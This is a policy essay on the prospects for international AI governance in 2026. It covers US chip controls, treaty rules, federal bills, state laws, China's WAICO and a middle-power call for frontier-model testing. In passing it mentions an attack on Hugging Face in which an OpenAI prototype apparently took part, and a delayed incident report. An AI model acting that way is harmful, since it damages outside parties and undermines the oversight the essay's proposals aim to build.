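*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting American AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. That describes the public argument well, but American practice is more mixed. Two days after Trump denounced the globalist scheme, he agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US also still belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes through its own institute.

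In his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The system would check weapons rather than AI itself, but if rivals could agree on how it worked and who ran it, they would have solved some of the secrecy and trust problems that checking AI would also raise.

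Pax Silica may also help with AI verification, though that is not its purpose. One of its projects, Pax Pass, will start in Panama and combine cargo checks with automated risk assessment for valuable AI goods, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Bean notes that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. An international register of chips would need similar records, but China would be unlikely to accept one run by a group that the United States created to compete with it. In November 2026, ten countries including India and the United States signed a further declaration that treats protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

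The administration thus opposes permanent bodies with authority over American companies, but accepts small groups, exchanges of information and technical work. This is real evidence that Washington would take part in confidence-building measures. But because none of these activities requires an American developer to limit what it does, they are very weak evidence that Washington would accept reciprocal limits.

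Participatory governance needs less federal consent than the other arrangements. Snohomish County did not need federal permission to ask its residents about AI, and any state could do the same on a larger scale. Federal policy becomes an obstacle when the subject is frontier AI, because an assembly can't usefully discuss model-release rules that the government refuses to publish.

### Chips

US controls on selling advanced chips to China began in October 2022 under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration has tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 it stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and that summer it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it decided to permit sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

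Chinese companies could also use the best chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, is meant to close that route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost access to rented chips abroad entirely. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new controls would test the fragile truce between the US and China.

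The administration can defend the rule on its own terms, because it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip while letting the same customer rent it in a neighbouring country. But the rule also affects an AI agreement in several ways, not all of them bad.

Current US policy gives China a reason to see American safety proposals as part of an attempt to hold it back. The government asking to inspect China's large data centres would be the same one that is trying to keep them small. A chip register would also create a practical problem for China, because a full declaration would reveal chips smuggled in against US law. China would probably want a promise that nobody would punish the buyers or seize the chips. That would be a sensible concession in return for an honest count, but it would anger Americans who want the law enforced.

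But the rule also gives the United States something to offer. It makes data centre operators outside China find out which of their customers are Chinese and how much compute those customers use, since the operators can't otherwise tell whether they need a licence. Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, cloud companies would provide much the same information about all their customers. An agreement could build on these records if the rules applied to both sides.

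The frequent changes do more damage than strictness alone would. A Chinese official offered chips in exchange for inspections would have to guess whether the offer would survive the next dispute. Congress may also limit what a president can offer. The Washington Sun reported in early December that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. If Congress fixed the controls in law, they would be more predictable, but an American negotiator could no longer relax them without Congress's approval.

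### Treaties that need 67 votes

A president can sign a treaty but can't ratify it without the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need substantial support from both.

Treaties can win the two-thirds majority they need in the Senate. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 and the New START nuclear treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010. But it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. In 2012, a convention on the rights of disabled people failed with 61 votes in favor and 38 against, although it was modelled partly on American law.

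Even if the United States approves a treaty, other states may not get everything it promises. When Congress passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse inspections that might threaten national security, although the convention does not allow such refusals. Congress could put the same exception in a law carrying out an AI agreement, and it might cover almost any frontier laboratory. Inspectors would also normally need a warrant to enter a private company that objected.

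The president has two other routes. One is for Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary law, which takes a majority in each house, although senators can usually delay a bill unless 60 of them vote to proceed. Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles this way in 1972. A 1961 law requires a treaty or legislation for an agreement that limits US armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament, but a limit that covered military training runs would probably need congressional approval.

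The president can also make an agreement alone, as Trump did with the incident channel. This is quick, but a successor can drop the agreement just as quickly. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Treaties are somewhat safer, because a president who withdraws usually has to give notice and may face more opposition. But George W. Bush still took the United States out of the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 without asking the Senate.

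The presidency has changed parties in five of the last seven elections. At that rate, if a new president from the other party dropped half of the executive agreements they inherited and one from the same party kept them all, an agreement would have about a 64% chance of surviving any one election (1 − 5/7 × 1/2) and about a 27% chance of surviving three. China could still find it worthwhile to exchange test results or hold back for a year at a time, since it could stop when the Americans did, but it would be rash to dismantle a data centre in return for a promise meant to last decades. Executive agreements therefore suit short, reversible exchanges, which are also the kind the two governments could check soonest.

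### A promise with nobody to carry it out

An executive order can guarantee little, because the next president can revoke it. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His own order of June 2026 relies on voluntary reviews, and export controls serve as an improvised way to force a company to withdraw a model. If the United States promised China today that no American company would release an untested model, no agency would have clear and lasting authority to enforce that promise.

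Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would change current US policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what they would let the government promise.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could stop a model it thought dangerous, which would improve on using export controls for that purpose. But without such standards, a foreign government could not tell in advance which models the United States would stop, so it could not easily check whether the United States was keeping its commitments.

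Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It fits the promise about untested models best. But a rule about release would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from testing the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could notice a problem during training, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Of the three, it is the only one that would clearly support an international promise to slow down. It is also the least advanced, and is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, about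 six months before the next president took office.

A law would be harder to undo than an executive order, but a regulator inside the Commerce Department would still answer to the president. It could approve everything, or favour some companies over others. The department also promotes American exports and runs the export controls on chips, so other governments might doubt that it would judge American models strictly. They would trust its decisions more if the law set public criteria, required written reasons and let the regulator share test results with foreign counterparts. Congress could add these provisions without a treaty.

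None of the proposals will pass easily. Any bill that Congress has not approved by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trump could veto a bill that does pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, whereas a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate alone.

### The states

A new president can't repeal state law, which makes it more stable than federal policy in that respect. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Frontier developers are based in California or sell there, so foreign governments already benefit from some of these duties. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

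The Trump administration wants to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal money. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. In the meantime, the dispute makes state law a less certain basis for planning. The administration reasonably objects that fifty different sets of rules would be hard on small companies, but a strong federal law would address that better than a ban that puts nothing in place of the state rules.

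US states can't fill the gap abroad on their own. The Constitution forbids them to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for binding agreements with foreign governments, but they can coordinate in looser ways. California linked its market for carbon emission permits to Quebec's in 2014. The first Trump administration sued to end the link, and a federal court ruled for California in 2020. California could also adopt the same AI incident report form as the EU or another country, with each side applying it under its own law. It could not bind the Pentagon or give foreign inspectors a right to enter a data centre.

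### What would still be there in 2029

| Obstacle | After the Trump administration | In China and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition in principle | A new president could end it at once | China supports a UN role but has not backed binding limits, and Russia wants decisions by consensus |
| Chip policy | Likely to continue in some form | China restricts exports of rare earth minerals |
| Treaty rules | Permanent, unless Americans amend the Constitution | Chinese leaders can join or leave agreements more easily |
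| No stable regulator | Lasts until Congress acts | The EU has one, while China's regulators answer to the Communist Party |

A president who favours global governance would probably also want to stay ahead of China. Bean describes American technological leadership as a bipartisan aim. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI but also wanted to limit the duties it would place on private companies. Such a president would therefore probably return to UN meetings and support common tests, but might not accept limits on American developers.

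American voters appear more open to AI regulation than President Trump is (The Irish Times, *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI*, 2026). In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This result helps the sponsors of the bills in Congress, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because the question did not mention inspectors, the UN or China. People who want American companies to obey American rules may still dislike foreign ones.

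The United States may be less isolated than China's public position suggests. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the General Assembly, neither China nor the United States supported them, according to Roytburg. China gives up little by favouring global rules while American opposition prevents anyone from writing them. If the United States dropped its opposition, China would have to say which limits it would accept.

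The two political systems also have opposite weaknesses as partners. An American president has to persuade senators, judges and possibly the states, so US promises are slow to make, although one that Congress has put into law takes some effort to withdraw. China has required many public AI services to register with the government since 2023, so its officials could probably carry out a new testing rule quickly. They could also drop it quickly, and Chinese courts and newspapers would be much less likely than American ones to reveal that they had. Verification would therefore matter more to the Americans, while China would gain more from US legislation that bound the next president.

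## Can other countries go ahead without the United States?

Other governments can act without waiting for Congress or a new American president, and in 2026 they began two separate efforts. China founded an organisation focused mainly on spreading AI, and a group of middle powers called for control of the most capable models. Neither effort has yet imposed a duty on a frontier developer. Nearly all of those developers are American or Chinese, so the middle powers' chances of success depend on what they can offer or withhold.

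### China's organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A Chinese official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature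 was the first to ratify the agreement, on November 6. Xinhua reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by then, but that China was still setting it up.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It also covers WAICO's structure, membership and decision procedures, but Xinhua's summary of it includes no voting formula or information on who will pay. WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that have technology with countries that need it, encourage open-source AI and support the UN's role.

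Xinhua says that joining will not affect members' cooperation with others or bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. These terms make WAICO easy to join, but they also suggest that it will not test models, inspect data centres or limit training. A member might get trained staff and cheaper software, but it would gain no say over what Chinese developers build.

### The September call

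On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Under their proposal, governments would coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region had access to trusted evaluation. UN members would "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

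The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders' call as a demand for binding safety measures. That is a fair description of what they asked of companies, but the leaders committed themselves to very little. They set no deadline, offered no money and did not promise to pass testing laws at home, though each could do so without another country's permission.

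The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were missing from the call. France, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India were also absent at the launch. Some of these countries prefer other forums. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom plans to seek common standards through the G20, and that Japan's prime minister pointed to the code of conduct that grew out of Japan's G7 presidency. Türkiye signed the call and also asked for a UN convention on AI.

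The call fits a wider idea that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, set out at Davos in January 2026, when he urged these countries to cooperate and warned that any not "at the table" would be "on the menu" (bne IntelliNews' *Carney leads middle power coalition drive as CANZUK gains traction* (2026)). Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) found that a gap between this rhetoric and real coordination appeared within weeks, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO allies. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, thinks the idea can progress only if the EU and its members play a major part. This is almost certainly true for AI, because the EU is the only member of the September group with binding rules for frontier models and a regulator that can fine their developers.

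### What they could withhold

| Lever | Main holders | What the United States could do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Access to markets | EU, United Kingdom, Japan, India | Impose tariffs or restrict chip exports |
| Chip-making supplies | Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Withhold American parts, or put defence guarantees in doubt |
| Data centre sites | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Malaysia, Canada | Refuse licences for the chips |
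| Public purchasing | Any government, preferably with others | Bring trade complaints or cut off models |
| Testing and research | EU, United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Singapore | Stop companies from sharing models |

A government can make safety testing a condition of sale in its market. Suppose meeting the condition costs a developer 3% of its worldwide revenue, and half of every extra dollar of sales is profit. The developer should comply if the countries imposing the rule buy more than 6% of what it sells. Ten countries that each buy 2% would probably keep the product if they acted together, though any one of them acting alone would probably lose it. If the developer also expected the delay to end its lead and reduce its revenue by 20%, complying would cost it 13% of revenue (the 3% plus half of the 20%), and the coalition would need to account for more than 26% of its sales.

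Carney says Canada and the EU together have an economy comparable in size to that of the United States (*Canada PM Carney Urges Middle Powers to Forge Third Path* (2026)). That scale should be enough to enforce a testing rule, if governments can withstand the American response. Tariffs would fall on carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and these industries would press their own governments to give way. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept such taxes or digital regulations.

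**Chip-making supplies.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a German company, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. The Netherlands could license new machines only to factories that record every AI chip they sell, which would give inspectors the beginnings of a chip register. But factories could keep using the machines they already have, so this condition would take years to have its full effect unless ASML also stopped servicing those machines. ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, and the US government could block their export. South Korea's memory makers and Taiwan's TSMC could interrupt the supply of chips much faster, but South Korea and Taiwan both rely on the United States for defence.

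Some developing countries have supplies of their own that they could use as leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and its prime minister linked the mineral to AI infrastructure at the UN in September. The country has already restricted exports, suspending them in February 2025 and replacing the ban with quotas that October. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries, so a ban would hurt carmakers long before it hurt AI developers.

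A country that hosts data centres can inspect them and require their operators to keep records. It has little bargaining power before construction, when the developer can choose another site, but much more afterwards. The UAE and Norway, which both signed the September call, are sites for large data centre projects involving American companies. But the UAE needs American licences for its chips, and these may depend partly on politics. According to a headline from MITSMR Middle East, the United States relaxed its curbs after the UAE's support in the Iran conflict.

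Governments could set conditions when they buy AI for hospitals, schools, tax offices and armies. Without passing a new law, Australia could refuse to buy from any developer that will not promise to report an incident within 72 hours, instead of the 84 days OpenAI took. Such a clause would be hard to attack as discrimination if it applied to every supplier. A single ministry that badly needs the best model has little bargaining power, so governments would do better to adopt the clause together, much as EU members bought vaccines jointly during the pandemic.

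Several middle powers have testing and research institutes that can find faults a developer has missed, but they rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. The US order against Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, which Digital Watch recounts, showed how quickly that access could end. Two days later, the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on Europe's dependence on American AI.

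One option is for other countries to build frontier models without the United States. AMC Insights (2026), a policy memo from Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data, and argues that they must otherwise depend on foreign models or fall behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. France, Germany and the European Commission planned a non-profit research effort on more reliable frontier models, and CFG, a European think tank, expected it to launch in early 2026.

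A joint laboratory would protect its members from being cut off and give them experts who understand frontier models from the inside. It would also add another competitor to the race, and in some models of AI races, developers take less care when they have more competitors. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, has a more modest aim. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she compares computing capacity to Finland's emergency reserves and says it has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Having enough capacity to run existing models through a dispute would make American threats less frightening and cost much less than catching up.

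### Do EU rules travel?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies come to follow EU rules worldwide. It happens when Europe is too large a market to leave and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making two. For AI, the second condition holds for only some rules. A developer normally trains a model once, so a safety test done for Europe also benefits users in Brazil. But a company can filter answers by location, so it can easily apply a rule about what the model may show users only in Europe.

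The record since 2025 is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the EU's code of practice existed, so their signing it isn't evidence that the EU changed what they do. Meta refused to sign. Its April 2025 licence for the Llama 4 models had already excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products built with the models. If a company can withhold a product from Europe, it doesn't have to change that product for everyone else.

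A stronger example came in January 2026, when users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and British and European regulators investigated. Within days, Musk's company stopped Grok's account on the social network X from editing photographs of real people in this way for all users, but blocked some related features only where they were illegal. California was also investigating, so the pressure was not only foreign. Still, countries with no frontier developer helped to change a product quickly. The harm was visible and the public was very angry, and neither can be expected when a laboratory skips a test.

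The EU has weakened its own position. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and in May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. American pressure was one reason, but the technical standards were also late, and dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause. One of them was ASML, whose chipmaking machines would give a coalition its best leverage over chips.

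The duties on frontier developers kept their original dates, so claims that Europe has given up on regulating them are wrong. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research may avoid most of the Act's requirements, and one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. EU rules can therefore make released models safer worldwide, but they are a poor way to control what American laboratories do internally.

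### Landmines and the criminal court

Two well-known agreements went ahead without the United States, China or Russia. One was the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996, Canada, frustrated by UN disarmament talks that required consensus, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 a day in 2013. The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting mines in 1992 and hardly used them for decades.

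Recent wars have shown that the great powers' absence weakens the mine ban treaty. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, and casualties that year were back to about 17 a day. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have now left the treaty because they fear Russia. Finland had accepted for years that the treaty bound it but not Russia, and withdrew when the danger seemed close. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before its leaders launched the call on AI.

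The International Criminal Court began work in 2002 and has more than 120 members. It has convicted militia leaders from Congo, Mali, Uganda and Sudan, and in 2025 it took custody of a former president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte. It can also charge citizens of countries that never joined, if the crime took place on a member's territory. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to American companies that sell AI in Europe.

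But the court has no police. It issued warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024, and neither has been arrested. The United States has also acted against the court. A 2002 law allows the president to use force to free Americans whom the court detains, and Washington cut aid to some members that would not promise to protect Americans from the court. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges. Yet in 2005 it let the Security Council refer the case of Darfur, in Sudan, to the court because that suited American policy.

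AI is a harder case than either. Each country that gave up landmines made its own fields safer regardless of what Russia did, and rich armies could manage without mines. Most of the countries behind the September call have no frontier model to give up, and the two countries that matter most regard theirs as central to their power. The precedents support starting without the United States on work that has value by itself, such as common incident reports, tests and purchasing rules, but they give little support to a treaty that would make its members hold back while others raced.

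### Two blocs, and China's place in one of them

If middle powers, Pax Silica and WAICO each write their own standards, a developer may have to satisfy all three or choose among them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart. Differing tests would mostly add expense, because a company can run more than one set. Incompatible definitions of an incident would be more dangerous, because a warning that one group considered urgent might never reach another.

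Countries could reduce the damage by joining more than one group. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, interprets Brazil's membership as a hedge between the United States and China. Brazil also signed a September declaration on multilateral cooperation with the EU, Canada and India, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. WAICO's published terms allow this, but the draft American letter to the countries that signed the Pax Silica summit statement would forbid them to join China's framework. Small states have good reason to resist that demand. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the separate efforts might eventually come together through UN processes.

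China makes a serious case for its organisation, WAICO. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argues that AI governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and leaves developing countries seriously under-represented. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries' call to close the AI divide. The *Economic Daily*'s argument is largely correct, and the UN's own advisers had already counted 118 countries that were in none of the leading initiatives.

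WAICO will probably reflect Chinese interests. China founded and hosts it, and is likely to supply much of the technology. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, argues that Beijing sees such bodies as a way to advance its own model. WAICO can't impose much directly because it has no power to regulate, but officials who learn to evaluate AI on Chinese systems may later buy those systems and copy the rules that come with them. Members could limit this by insisting on shared funding, an elected head from another country and training that covers AI models from outside China as well. It would also be a good sign if WAICO published a critical assessment of a Chinese AI model.

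### Access before limits

Many governments care more about getting AI than about slowing it. Mills reports that, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Even if all of them were Nvidia H100s, they would need almost eight years to do a 10^26 FLOP training run that 29,000 H100s could finish in 100 days.

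Jahangir and Hendrix collected the resulting views at the UN in September. Nigeria's vice president said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

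There is already an example of what Pakistan worries about. When the US government eased its restrictions on Mythos in June, American companies and agencies got the model back first. A hospital network abroad that wanted to find flaws in its own software could not use the best tool, even though criminals might soon have a similar one. Safety rules that only the leading countries control could easily lead to more cases like this.

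Limits on AI conflict less with access to it than these speeches suggest. A rule for the few largest training runs would not stop a clinic in Lagos from using an existing model, and an unsafe model would harm the clinic too. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, whose text says oversight should not widen the gap in access. But developing countries have heard such assurances before, and WAICO is offering them training and technology now. The middle powers could compete by funding shared computing capacity and tests in African and Asian languages, and by letting any country that adopts their purchasing rules use the results.
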